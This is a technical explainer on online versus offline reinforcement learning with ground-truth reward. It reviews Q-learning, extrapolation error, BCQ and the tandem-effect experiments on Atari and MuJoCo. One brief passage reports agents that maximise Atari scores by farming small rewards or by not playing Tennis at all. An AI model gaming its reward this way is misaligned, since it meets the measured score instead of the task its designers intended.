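# Online and offline reinforcement learning on benchmarks with ground-truth reward

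## Online learning, offline learning and ground-truth reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to make a series of decisions from a numerical reward. The agent acts, its environment responds, and the reward measures how well that went, but nobody tells the agent which decision was correct. In online reinforcement learning, the agent learns while it acts and sees the results of its own choices. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call "batch" reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed record of what another agent did and can't try anything itself.

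A hospital cannot let a half-trained program experiment on patients, but it can use offline learning to train one on years of treatment records. However, a common view in the field is that online learning performs better when the environment itself supplies the true reward. The two works usually cited for this view are an experimental paper, *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), and a tutorial, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020). How much they support it depends on some definitions and one equation.

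### States, actions and the Q-function

The usual mathematical model of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$, and gives the agent a reward $r$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy but not the environment.

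The agent's goal is a high return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards relative to immediate ones. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value when $\gamma = 0.99$ and almost nothing when $\gamma = 0.9$.

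Most of the algorithms in this literature use a Q-function. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. If the agent has an accurate Q-function for the best possible policy, it can act well simply by taking the available action with the highest value. Estimating these values is harder. The agent has to do it from transitions, each of which records a state, an action, the reward and the next state.

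Q-learning, an algorithm from Christopher Watkins's 1989 doctoral thesis, revises the estimate one transition at a time:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

The bracket on the right is the target, which is the reward the agent just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, according to the current estimates. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target. If the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best next action has an estimated value of 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate moves from 5 to 5.5.

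Only 1 of those 10 points is a measurement. The other 9 come from the Q-function's own opinion of the next state. Training one estimate towards another in this way is bootstrapping, and it means that a mistake about one state spreads to the states that lead to it. The maximum adds a further hazard, because it ranges over every action available in $s'$, including actions that nobody has ever tried there. If the guess for an untried action happens to be much too high, the maximum will select that guess. (Fujimoto and colleagues named the resulting mistakes extrapolation error.)

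The update does not depend on who chose the action $a$ or why, so Q-learning is an off-policy method, meaning that it can learn about a good policy from data that a different policy gathered. Its estimates provably converge to the optimal values if the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, lowers the learning rate on a suitable schedule, and samples every possible transition without end. This result holds whatever the source of the transitions, so learning from a fixed dataset is sound in principle. However, no realistic dataset contains every possible transition.

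Tables are also impractical for large problems, so modern systems replace them with neural networks. The best-known example is the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari games from the screen image. It trains a network to output a value for each action. To keep training stable, it computes the targets with a second copy of the network that it updates less often. A robot's motors accept a continuous range of commands, so an algorithm can't list every action and pick the one with the highest value. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG) solves this by adding another network, the actor, which learns to output the action with the highest value under the Q-network.

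### The replay buffer and three sources of data

DQN and DDPG store past transitions in a large replay buffer and train on random samples from it. When the buffer is full, new transitions replace the oldest. The agent can reuse each transition in many updates, and random sampling reduces the strong correlation between consecutive transitions in the training data.

Levine and colleagues describe a generic version of the algorithm as a loop. The agent acts for $S$ steps, mostly choosing the action it rates highest but sometimes a random one, and adds the results to the buffer. It then performs some number of updates on samples from the buffer. Their tutorial opens with a diagram of three settings that people often confuse, which differ in where the training data come from.

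In on-policy learning, the current policy generates all the data. The agent collects a set of episodes, updates its policy, and discards the episodes because they came from the old policy. The simplest policy-gradient methods work this way. They use data inefficiently, but the data always come from the policy being updated.

DQN and DDPG normally learn off-policy from fresh data. The buffer holds transitions from many past versions of the policy, and the latest version keeps adding more. Fujimoto and colleagues use an older name for this, "growing batch" learning, and stress that it is less off-policy than it sounds. The current policy, or a recent version of it, fills the buffer while acting with a little random noise, so the data stay close to what the current policy does.

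In fully offline learning, a behaviour policy, which may be unknown or a mixture of several policies, produces a dataset once. The learner trains on that dataset without interacting with the environment. Adapting the generic loop to this setting only requires filling the buffer in advance and setting $S$ to zero. The update rule and the network stay the same.

"Off-policy" describes what an algorithm can do with data, while "offline" describes whether any more data will arrive. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that any off-policy method could in theory work offline, but that these methods often fail in practice because their designers assumed that further interaction would correct mistakes. Levine and colleagues describe how an online agent that overrates an action will take it, get a worse result than it expected, and lower its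 estimate. An offline agent can't try the action, so it never gets this correction.

The word "online" also has more than one meaning. The tutorial and the survey both use it for the on-policy setting in their diagrams. In the debate over online and offline learning, it means that the learner can keep acting, so an agent with a replay buffer and a live environment is an online learner.

### Atari, MuJoCo and the meaning of ground truth

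Most of the experiments use one of two families of simulated tasks. The Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced in a paper of the same name, lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent sees the 160-by-210-pixel screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The reward at each step is typically the change in the game's score since the previous frame. Bellemare and colleagues valued the games partly because independent companies had made them, so no researcher could have shaped the tasks to suit a favourite method.

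MuJoCo is a physics engine used for benchmark tasks with simple simulated robots. Hopper is a single leg that must hop forwards, and HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional, two-legged runner. The state consists mainly of joint positions and speeds, and an action is a set of motor torques. The reward is a short formula, mostly forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. Fujimoto and colleagues ran their experiments on MuJoCo tasks without changing the reward functions.

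In both online and offline learning, the environment's rules compute the reward, and researchers rank policies by the same reward the agent trains on. "Ground truth" here refers to that shared reward. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the phrase in the same way, to distinguish methods that receive such a reward from methods that must learn from preferences.

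On Atari, the training objective differs slightly from the published score, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. The published score is the plain sum of rewards over an episode, but agents usually train on a discounted sum. DQN also replaces each reward with its sign, so a 10-point target and a 200-point target give the same reward in training. Both changes are fixed arithmetic on the true score and don't require a model to estimate the reward, and an experimenter can apply them equally to online and offline learners.

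The other qualification is that "ground truth" refers only to how researchers keep score, and the score may not measure what people would call playing well. Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring the main goal. In the original benchmark, doing nothing got the best results of any agent on Tennis, because an agent that doesn't play loses no points.

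An offline learner also has ground-truth reward, because every transition in its dataset includes the reward that the environment actually returned. But it has to estimate the value of actions that the dataset doesn't record, whereas an online agent can take any available action and observe its true consequences. The experimenter evaluates both in the same way, by running the finished policy in the simulator and adding up the rewards.

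That final test is easy to run for a game but may be impossible for a medical treatment. The Atari emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed of the console. Researchers can therefore measure offline learning very precisely on such tasks, although they don't need it there because an agent can learn by playing the game.

### What the claim says, and what the two works did

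Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) write in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that "online RL has a clear advantage" when the learner has access to ground-truth reward during its interactions. They treat the performance difference as well established and cite Fujimoto and colleagues, Levine and colleagues, and a 2021 paper by Ostrovski and colleagues.

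A more explicit version of the claim is that, when a task's environment computes the reward and all policies are judged by that reward, an agent that keeps gathering data with its current policy will achieve a higher return than one that has only a fixed dataset.

Even this version of the claim does not specify the dataset, the algorithms or how much data each side gets, and it cannot be true for every choice of these. If the task is small and the dataset includes every possible transition many times over, then by the convergence theorem Q-learning on that dataset will approach the optimal policy, which no online agent can beat. So the claim has to be an empirical generalisation about the datasets and algorithms people actually use, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

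Fujimoto and colleagues trained standard agents, chiefly DDPG, on fixed data and found that these did much worse than the agent that had gathered the data. The same paper introduces an offline algorithm, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which matched or beat the data-gathering policy on every task they tried. The paper is therefore evidence of both the weakness and the promise of offline learning. Levine and colleagues wrote a tutorial that explains why offline learning is hard and reviews the remedies. Its graph of an agent getting worse as offline training continues comes from an earlier paper by Kumar and colleagues. Neither the BCQ paper nor the tutorial compared the best online method with the best offline method on equal amounts of data.

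The two standard citations support a narrower claim than the one they are usually cited for, though the broader claim may still be true. The exact scope matters because language models trained from human preferences have no ground-truth reward. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual online procedure as optimising the model against a reward model that is itself fitted to the preference data.

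### Three opponents for an offline learner

To say that offline learning "does worse" is to say nothing until one names the opponent. Three different opponents appear in this literature.

One baseline for an offline learner is the agent that gathered its data. This comparison tests whether the learner makes good use of the dataset. A learner that scores lower has failed to recover behaviour in the dataset, and one that scores higher has improved on the agent. The difficulty of the comparison depends entirely on the agent, since a weak behaviour policy is easy to beat. If the agent added random noise to its actions to explore, the average episode in the log will understate what the agent could do.

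Experimenters can also compare an offline learner with the same algorithm given access to the environment. This comparison comes closest to measuring the value of interaction, because the algorithm stays fixed while the interaction changes. But it favors online learning if the algorithm is DQN or DDPG, which were designed to run online, so a poor offline result may reflect a bad choice of algorithm. The online learner also chooses its own data, so the two learners end up with different datasets unless the experimenter makes them share one.

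The last comparison is with the best online agent anyone has trained on the task. It is the relevant comparison for a practitioner who has a simulator and wants the highest score. It is also the least controlled, since the online agent may have had a better algorithm, far more data and more careful tuning, as well as the ability to interact with the environment.

Conclusions about offline learning can depend on which scores are compared, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the episodes in a dataset average 2,000 points. A standard algorithm scores 500 when trained on that dataset and 3,000 when it can play the game itself. A method designed for offline learning scores 2,400 from the same dataset, and the best online agent on record scores 5,000. From these same measurements, one paper could compare the 500 with the 3,000 and conclude that offline learning fails, while another could compare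 the 2,400 with the 2,000 and conclude that it works.

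## The 2019 experiment: agents that fail on data that taught another agent

A DDPG agent normally trains on data collected by policies close to its current one, so its successes are weak evidence that it can learn from another agent's data. To test this harder case, Fujimoto and colleagues let one DDPG agent gather data, then trained a second DDPG agent, with new randomly initialized networks, on that data alone.

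### Three datasets from one hopping leg

The main task was Hopper, and the second agent faced it with three different datasets.

For the "final buffer" dataset, the first agent trained for a million time steps with random noise added to its motor commands (Gaussian noise of 0.5, where 0.1 is standard). The researchers kept every transition from training because they wanted varied data that covered most of what the second agent might try.

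In the "concurrent" run, the two agents trained side by side for a million steps. The first agent acted with the standard amount of noise and stored the results in a buffer. Both agents trained on samples from that buffer, so they had the same data, and they made the same number of updates.

For the "imitation" dataset, the first agent finished its training and then recorded a million transitions as an expert. The researchers trained 15 candidate experts and used the best five.

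Every 5,000 steps, they ran the second agent for ten episodes without noise and averaged its returns. To check whether its Q-function was accurate, they also took 100 state-action pairs from the buffer, ran the simulator onwards from each under the agent's current policy, and added up the discounted rewards. An accurate Q-function would have predicted roughly those totals. They repeated everything with five random seeds.

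On all three datasets, the second agent performed much worse than the first, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The paper shows these results as learning curves and has no table of returns, so its argument depends on how consistently the second agent failed. In the concurrent run, the gap appeared in every trial, and only the second agent's value estimates were unstable.

The concurrent result is the strangest of the three. *Offline (Batch) Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an early online review of this literature, identifies only two differences between the agents, the random starting networks and the random draws of training samples, and doubts that either could matter so much. Any two ordinary runs of DDPG differ in both ways, and they don't usually end with one success and one failure. But the agents here also differ in a third way, because only the first agent's mistakes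 affect what goes into the buffer. If its Q-function overrates some movement of the leg, the agent performs that movement and the disappointing result becomes training data. The second agent starts from different random weights and overrates different movements, but it sees their results only if the first agent happens to try them. Fujimoto and colleagues give much the same explanation, that a difference between the initial policies is enough to let errors build up. Their experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. A larger study later used the same two-agent design.

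Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions and ignores the rewards, did better on the expert dataset than any other method the researchers tried, so the data contained what an agent needs to hop well. DDPG failed with the same data plus the rewards, which suggests the problem lay in the algorithm. An expert takes very few bad actions, so the dataset had almost no evidence that such actions are bad. The agent soon drifted towards actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates rapidly diverged.

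The researchers repeated the experiment on HalfCheetah and on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, and report similar results in the supplement. They also tested a version of DQN that splits each motor command into ten levels, and its value estimates were unstable too. A fourth dataset, "imperfect demonstrations", held 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. Behaviour cloning also did poorly on this dataset because it cannot distinguish the expert's good actions from the random ones. BCQ, the paper's own offline algorithm, scored well above the noisy expert.

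DDPG succeeded offline only on two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, where it learned from 5,000 steps of purely random actions. These problems are so small that random behaviour covers most of what can happen in them. The failure therefore depends on how much of the problem the data cover. The published abstract's claim that algorithms such as DQN and DDPG are "incapable of learning" from data uncorrelated with their current policy is stronger than the paper's supplement supports.

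### Where extrapolation error comes from

DDPG trains its Q-function towards the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

The reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ come from the dataset, but the policy being trained chooses the next action, $\pi(s')$, and the dataset may not contain that action in that state. Fujimoto and colleagues define extrapolation error as the error in a value estimate that arises when the policy picks an action that is missing or rare in the data for that state. They trace it to three related causes.

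Absent data is the plainest of them. If the dataset has nothing close to a given state and action, the network's output there depends on how it happens to generalise from the nearest examples, and it can be wrong by any amount. A million transitions sounds like a lot, but Hopper's state has 11 numbers and its action has three. Dividing each number into just ten levels gives $10^{14}$ combinations, and a million transitions can touch at most one in a hundred million of them. (Most of the combinations are poses that a hopping leg never reaches, so the real shortage is less extreme.)

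Model bias arises when the same action can have different outcomes. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 points one time in ten, and otherwise to a state worth −2. On average it is worth −0.8. If the dataset records the action only once, on a lucky occasion, the learner will treat it as worth 10, because the outcomes in the data don't match the true odds. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so model bias can't explain the Hopper results, though it can matter in noisier environments.

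Training mismatch can occur even when the dataset has enough examples of everything. The learner samples transitions uniformly, so training mostly reduces the network's error on transitions that are common in the dataset. If the current policy spends most of its time in states that make up 1% of the data, those states get 1% of the weight in training. Giving more weight to transitions that the current policy would produce could reduce the mismatch, but only if the dataset contains those transitions.

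The same failure can occur without neural networks. The supplement describes a tiny environment with two states and two actions, in which the only reward is 1 point for taking action $a_1$ in state $s_0$. The dataset holds two transitions, both from optimal behaviour: $a_1$ in $s_0$, which earns the point and leads to $s_1$, and $a_0$ in $s_1$, which earns nothing and leads back to $s_0$. The researchers apply an older method that values an action by averaging over recorded uses of the same action, giving more weight to similar states. Because the dataset has only one example of each action, the method gives each action the same value in both states. At a discount of 0.99, that is about 50.25 for $a_1$ and 49.75 for $a_0$. These values are exactly right for the recorded state-action pairs, but the policy also depends on the values of the unrecorded pairs, so it takes $a_1$ everywhere, including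 in $s_1$, where it earns nothing.

### Why the errors grow upwards

Extrapolation error is as likely to be too low as too high, but Q-learning takes the maximum over its estimates, which favors those that are too high. For example, a state might have three untried actions, each truly worth 0, whose estimates are independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. The average error is zero, but the maximum is +1 unless all three estimates are −1, which happens one time in eight, so the maximum averages 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75. DDPG's actor has the same effect because it is trained to choose actions with high estimated values.

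Fujimoto and colleagues point out that extrapolation error may help an online agent explore, because overestimated values draw it towards actions it knows little about. Trying those actions then corrects the overestimates. An offline agent can't try them, so the errors remain and can grow.

A small example shows how bad this can get. There is one state, and the discount factor is 0.99. The dataset records only one action, which earns no reward and leads back to the same state, so its true value is 0. A second action is available but has never been tried. The network generalises from the first action and always values the second at 1.2 times as much.

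Let the network's initial estimate for the recorded action be 1, an ordinary accident of random initialisation. The unrecorded action then has an estimate of 1.2, and the maximum selects it. The new target for the recorded action is

$$0 + 0.99 \times 1.2 \times 1 = 1.188$$

Training raises the estimate for the recorded action to 1.188. This lifts the estimate for the unrecorded action to about 1.43, which raises the next target again. Each of these backups multiplies the estimate by 1.188. If the learner can take the maximum only over recorded actions, the target is 0.99 times the old estimate.

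| Backups | Maximum over all actions | Maximum over recorded actions only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2.37 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 5.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 31.4 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 983 | 0.67 |

After 20 backups, the unrestricted estimate has grown about 31-fold and its growth is still accelerating, even though every reward in the dataset is zero. The restricted estimate shrinks slowly towards the true value.

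The estimate also grows with factors smaller than 1.2, as long as the factor times the discount is more than 1. At a discount of 0.99, any overestimate above about 1% is enough. With a factor of 1.02, a thousand backups multiply the estimate by more than 17,000.

With the same network and the same bias, the error grows without limit if the initial estimate is too high but shrinks if it is too low. If the estimate for the recorded action starts at −1, the estimate for the unrecorded action is −1.2, so the maximum selects the recorded action, and its estimate moves to −0.99 and on towards zero.

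Some extrapolation errors don't make the value estimate diverge. Suppose the network values the unrecorded action at 0.2 more than the recorded one, instead of 1.2 times as much. The estimate then settles at 19.8, where the discount exactly offsets the 0.2 added at each backup, so an error of 0.2 grows to nearly 20. This may be why some of the value curves in the experiment were unstable while others diverged.

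An online agent in this example would try the unrecorded action almost at once, because it has the higher estimate. Both actions would then be in the data. If the newly tried action also earned nothing and returned to the same state, each backup would set both estimates to 0.99 times the larger of the two, and the error would shrink.

### When a policy's value can be exact

Restricting the maximum to recorded actions worked in the example, and Fujimoto and colleagues prove that it works more generally when the learner stores its values in a table instead of a neural network.

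A dataset can be used to define an artificial environment with the same states and actions as the real one, but with transition probabilities equal to the frequencies in the data. If an action led to state A three times and to state B once, the artificial environment sends the agent to A with probability 3/4. An action with no records ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the value the table held for that action before training began. Q-learning on the dataset converges to the best possible values for this artificial environment, where an untried action can be worth taking just because its initial estimate was high.

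For a policy $\pi$, the extrapolation error of a state-action pair is the true value minus the value in the artificial environment:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi_{\mathcal{B}}(s,a)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ stands for the dataset (the "batch"). Write $p$ for the real transition probabilities and $p_{\mathcal{B}}$ for the recorded frequencies. The error then satisfies

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(p(s'|s,a) - p_{\mathcal{B}}(s'|s,a)\big)\Big(r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\, Q^\pi_{\mathcal{B}}(s',a')\Big) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\, \epsilon(s',a')$$

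The first part is new error from the current step, caused by the gap between the real and the recorded probabilities. It is larger when that gap involves valuable states. The second part is error passed back from later steps, with a discount. If the recorded probabilities are right everywhere the policy goes, no step adds new error, so there is none to pass back and the total is zero.

Conversely, if the probabilities are wrong somewhere the policy goes, the mistake will show up under at least one reward function. The theorem covers all reward functions because the mistakes might cancel by luck for a particular one.

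In a deterministic environment, each action in a given state has exactly one outcome, so a single record is enough to get its probability right. The paper's central theorem is that, in such an environment, the dataset gives a policy's value without error, whatever the reward function, if and only if the dataset contains every action the policy takes in every state it visits. The paper calls such a policy "batch-constrained". At least one exists whenever the starting state is in the data and every recorded transition leads either to the end of an episode or to a state with its own record. Data in the form of complete episodes always meet this condition. If outcomes are random, matching the true probabilities exactly may take infinitely many records.

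In a deterministic environment, Q-learning with the restricted maximum then converges to the best batch-constrained policy. From any state in the dataset, this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy, and it can do better by combining parts of different episodes. Suppose one episode scores 5 points before a crossroads and none after it, while another scores none before the same crossroads and 5 after it. A policy that follows the first episode to the crossroads and the second from there scores 10, using only steps that are in the data.

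This guarantee is relative to the behaviour policy, and an online agent is harder to match. If no episode in the dataset includes the move that wins the game, the best batch-constrained policy will not include it either, whereas an online agent can try it. The theorem is also hard to apply directly to Hopper, because joint angles and motor commands are continuous and an exact state-action pair almost never occurs twice. An algorithm therefore has to accept pairs that are close to those in the dataset, and it needs some way to judge what counts as close. BCQ does this with a learned model of the recorded actions.

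### How much of the failure belonged to DDPG

The experiment varied the data but used only two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and the modified DQN. Both were several years old by 2019, and their settings came from online use. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2019) tested whether the choice of algorithm mattered. It recreated the final buffer experiment on three MuJoCo tasks, with the same heavy noise and a million steps of DDPG data, and trained several agents offline. DDPG again did poorly, but TD3, a 2018 successor to DDPG, scored well above the average return in the data and roughly equalled BCQ.

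TD3 trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their estimates in the target, which its designers introduced to reduce overestimation in online learning. It has no rule about staying near the data. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that extrapolation error may explain the failure on varied data only for weak learners such as DDPG. Their result is compatible with the mechanism in the worked example, since taking the lower of two estimates directly counters overestimation. But it is evidence against the idea that no standard algorithm could learn from the final buffer data.

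The result also has limits. The average return in the data is a modest target, because it includes the agent's early training and its deliberate noise. Agarwal and colleagues also recreated only the final buffer, the most varied of the three datasets. Newer algorithms don't always work on other data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) reports that SAC, another widely used algorithm from 2018, fails on continuous control tasks when trained offline without modification. In those experiments, behaviour cloning came close to the best possible performance when the data were of medium or high quality.

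Two further tests in the supplement to the Hopper paper help explain why the agents fail. In the first, Fujimoto and colleagues trained groups of four or ten Q-networks on the expert data and taught a policy to choose the actions on which the networks agreed most. The value estimates became stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ, so runaway values are not the whole problem, as the two-state example had already suggested. In the second, BCQ was allowed to move further from the recorded actions. The further it could move, the worse it performed and the less stable its value estimates became. This is good evidence that distance from the data harms performance, at least when the data come from an expert.

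Later descriptions of the problem are milder than the original abstract. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that most off-policy algorithms can run offline but "tend to under-perform" because of extrapolation error. This claim is easier to defend than the abstract's "incapable", given the success of TD3 and of DDPG on the toy problems.

### Nine Atari games and one behaviour policy

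The main Hopper experiments all used simulated bodies with continuous actions. Atari games have only a few discrete actions, so a learner can at least consider them all, and it was not obvious that the same failure would occur there. Later that year, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) tested algorithms on nine Atari games in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

The researchers first trained a DQN agent online for 10 million steps, a fifth of the usual amount. This partly trained agent then stopped learning and kept playing to produce a new dataset of 10 million transitions. In 80% of its episodes it chose a random action one time in five, and in the rest it almost always followed its policy, so about 16% of the attempted actions in the dataset were random. The offline agents trained on this dataset and made four times as many updates as the online DQN. The researchers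 used three random seeds per game.

Besides DQN, the experiment tested QR-DQN and REM, two standard off-policy algorithms that had looked promising offline. QR-DQN estimates the whole spread of possible returns instead of only the average, and REM trains many value estimates together in random mixtures. The experiment also tested a discrete-action version of BCQ and KL-Control, an offline method from dialogue-system research, which penalises the agent for departing from the behaviour policy.

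The three standard algorithms performed poorly, despite having as many transitions as the online DQN and four times as many updates. QR-DQN was the best of them, but it generally scored below the behaviour policy, which took some random actions, and even further below the online DQN playing without that noise.

KL-Control often started well and then collapsed. Its value estimates diverged downwards, the opposite direction from the worked example. This is probably because its targets use the lowest of several estimates, which replaces the upward bias of taking a maximum with a downward one. It played well on Enduro and Seaquest, where its estimates stayed stable. Fujimoto and colleagues did little tuning of any method and note that better settings might have kept KL-Control stable on the other games.

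BCQ beat every other offline method on all nine games, but on most of them it only matched the online DQN that had generated the data. The researchers therefore describe the result as closer to "robust imitation" than to true offline reinforcement learning. *Offline (Batch) Reinforcement Learning* adds that a partly trained DQN is a weak baseline, and that BCQ's scores rose quickly to about the DQN's level and then stopped improving.

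The comparison with online DQN also can't show whether the offline agents were at a disadvantage because they couldn't interact with the environment or because their data was narrower. Both sides had 10 million transitions, but the online agent's came from every stage of its training, while the offline agents' came from one finished policy with some random actions mixed in. Fujimoto and colleagues chose a single policy because companies often run one fixed policy for a while and learn from its logs, though the 2020 review calls the realism of that choice "highly debatable". The choice matters a great deal, since QR-DQN and REM had already done well offline when Agarwal and colleagues trained them on the complete training history of a DQN agent.

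## Experiments that isolate the cause

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, tested whether more data would keep an offline learner from failing. They trained SAC offline on HalfCheetah, using expert datasets of several sizes, and kept training for a long time. The agent's return rose for a while and then fell sharply, and larger datasets generally didn't prevent this. The returns were negative, which on this task means that the agent mostly ran backwards or wasted effort. Its Q-values, however, were positive and so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale.

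### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

The curve looks like overfitting, where a network memorises accidental details of its training examples and gets worse on new ones. More examples usually cure overfitting, because these details differ between examples and average out. But a Q-learner, unlike an image classifier trained on fixed labels, computes its own targets and recomputes them as its estimates change. The estimates that go wrong are also for actions the expert never took, and ten times as many recordings of the same expert still contain almost none of those actions.

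Kumar and colleagues express the problem as an inequality. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the gap between the estimated and the optimal value after $k$ rounds of training, and let $\delta_k(s,a)$ be the amount by which the network misses its targets in round $k$. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

Training reduces $\delta$ only for the state-action pairs in the dataset, and the maximum passes the errors of other pairs back to earlier states. The researchers also mapped the errors in a small grid world where the recorded agent usually heads for the wrong corner. Ordinary updates carried large errors from rarely visited squares into well-visited ones.

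Their most useful evidence came from changing which policy produced the data. They trained TD3, without offline safeguards, on a million transitions each from an expert policy and a random one. TD3 often did well on the random data and failed on the expert data. This result is surprising, but it fits the inequality because a random policy tries every action equally often, so no action is missing from the data.

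The paper's own algorithm, BEAR, lets the learner choose only among actions that the behaviour policy was reasonably likely to take. It was much more stable than TD3, although its performance still sometimes declined in long training runs. Kumar and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping from actions outside the data was a key source of the instability. However, all the Q-functions in their experiments learned by bootstrapping, so the experiments can't show whether an agent would also fail without bootstrapping.

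### Two agents and one stream of data

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked the movements of two kittens so that both saw much the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the kitten in control developed adequate vision. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes an equivalent experiment on Atari, which is also a stricter version of the 2019 concurrent experiment. An active and a passive agent start with different random networks and train on the same batches of transitions in the same order, but only the active agent generates the data.

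Both agents use Double DQN, a variant of DQN in which the current network picks the best next action and the older copy estimates its value. This reduces the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum. Training lasts 200 rounds of a million steps each, and the replay buffer holds the latest million transitions. After every round, the researchers measure each agent's score over 500,000 steps of play.

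Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn from the same data its twin learned from. This also happened on small control problems, on simplified versions of Atari games, and with R2D2, a much larger distributed agent. Ostrovski and colleagues call this the tandem effect.

The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, their highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of the states in the buffer, averaged over the games. The passive network's values were far too high and kept growing in only about 12 of the 57 games, so runaway values like those on HalfCheetah can't explain most of the failures.

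Ostrovski and colleagues consider three explanations, which may work together:

- **Bootstrapping** may amplify small errors in the passive agent's estimates.
- **The data distribution** may contain too few examples of actions that the active agent considers inferior.
- **Function approximation**, the use of a network instead of a table, may make the agent generalise wrongly from common actions to rare ones.

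The researchers changed one part of the set-up at a time to separate the possible causes. They ran most of these tests on four games: Pong and Breakout, which standard agents largely master, and the harder Seaquest and Space Invaders.

### Training on the active agent's targets

If the passive agent fails because its own estimates corrupt its targets, better targets should prevent the failure. A Double DQN target depends on the choice of the next action and the estimated value of that action. To test this explanation, the researchers took one or both from the active agent's networks.

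| Who picks the next action | Who supplies its value | Passive agent's values compared with the active agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Passive | Too high |
| Passive | Active | About the same |
| Active | Passive | Too low |
| Active | Active | About the same |

The passive agent did substantially worse than the active one in all four versions. In the last version, both networks received identical targets for identical transitions, and those targets had taught the active agent to play well. The passive agent still failed on all but the easiest games. (Pong is unusually forgiving, since it has only three actions and the choice between them often doesn't matter.)

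An agent can have good targets and still play badly. Suppose, for example, that the active agent nearly always takes an action worth 10 points, and that a rarely tried alternative is worth 6. Both networks learn the 10 correctly. If the active network's estimate for the alternative drifts up to 11, the agent tries it, gets 6, and lowers the estimate. If the passive network's estimate drifts up to 11, the active agent keeps taking its usual action, so the data rarely include the alternative and the error is rarely corrected. The passive agent then picks the alternative whenever it plays, because it ranks that action first even though its values are almost right on average.

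This experiment is evidence against bootstrapping as the root cause. It also shows that bootstrapping contributes to the overestimation, which disappeared once the active agent supplied the values.

### Exploration noise and larger buffers

The active agent normally takes its preferred action and occasionally a random one. Ostrovski and colleagues varied how often it acted at random. The more random actions the data contained, the closer the passive agent came to the active agent's score. This supports the data explanation, but random actions also hurt the active agent in games that need precise control, so the gap could have narrowed partly because the active agent scored lower. The researchers therefore reported both relative and absolute scores.

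Another experiment used "sticky actions", a different kind of randomness in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous command instead of carrying out the new one. This had no substantial effect on the gap. Sticky actions make the game less predictable, but they don't add commands that the active agent would otherwise have avoided, so noise seems to help only when it puts new actions into the data.

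Next, the researchers gave the passive agent a larger replay buffer, while the active agent continued to train on its latest million transitions. This helped somewhat, but mostly delayed the passive agent's decline. The result again supports the data explanation. It may also partly reconcile the tandem effect with the strong offline results that Agarwal and colleagues got from a DQN agent's complete training history. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that dataset size explains the difference.

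### Two identical copies

In the experiments so far, the agents started with different random networks, so a small initial difference that grew during training could have caused the failure. To rule this out, the researchers trained a single agent normally for part of its training, then split it into two identical copies. The active copy stopped learning but kept playing, while the passive copy kept learning from the active copy's data.

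The passive copy's performance decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games, even though it started as a skilled player and its data came from exactly its own policy. Passive training was therefore bad at maintaining an agent's skill as well as at teaching it to play.

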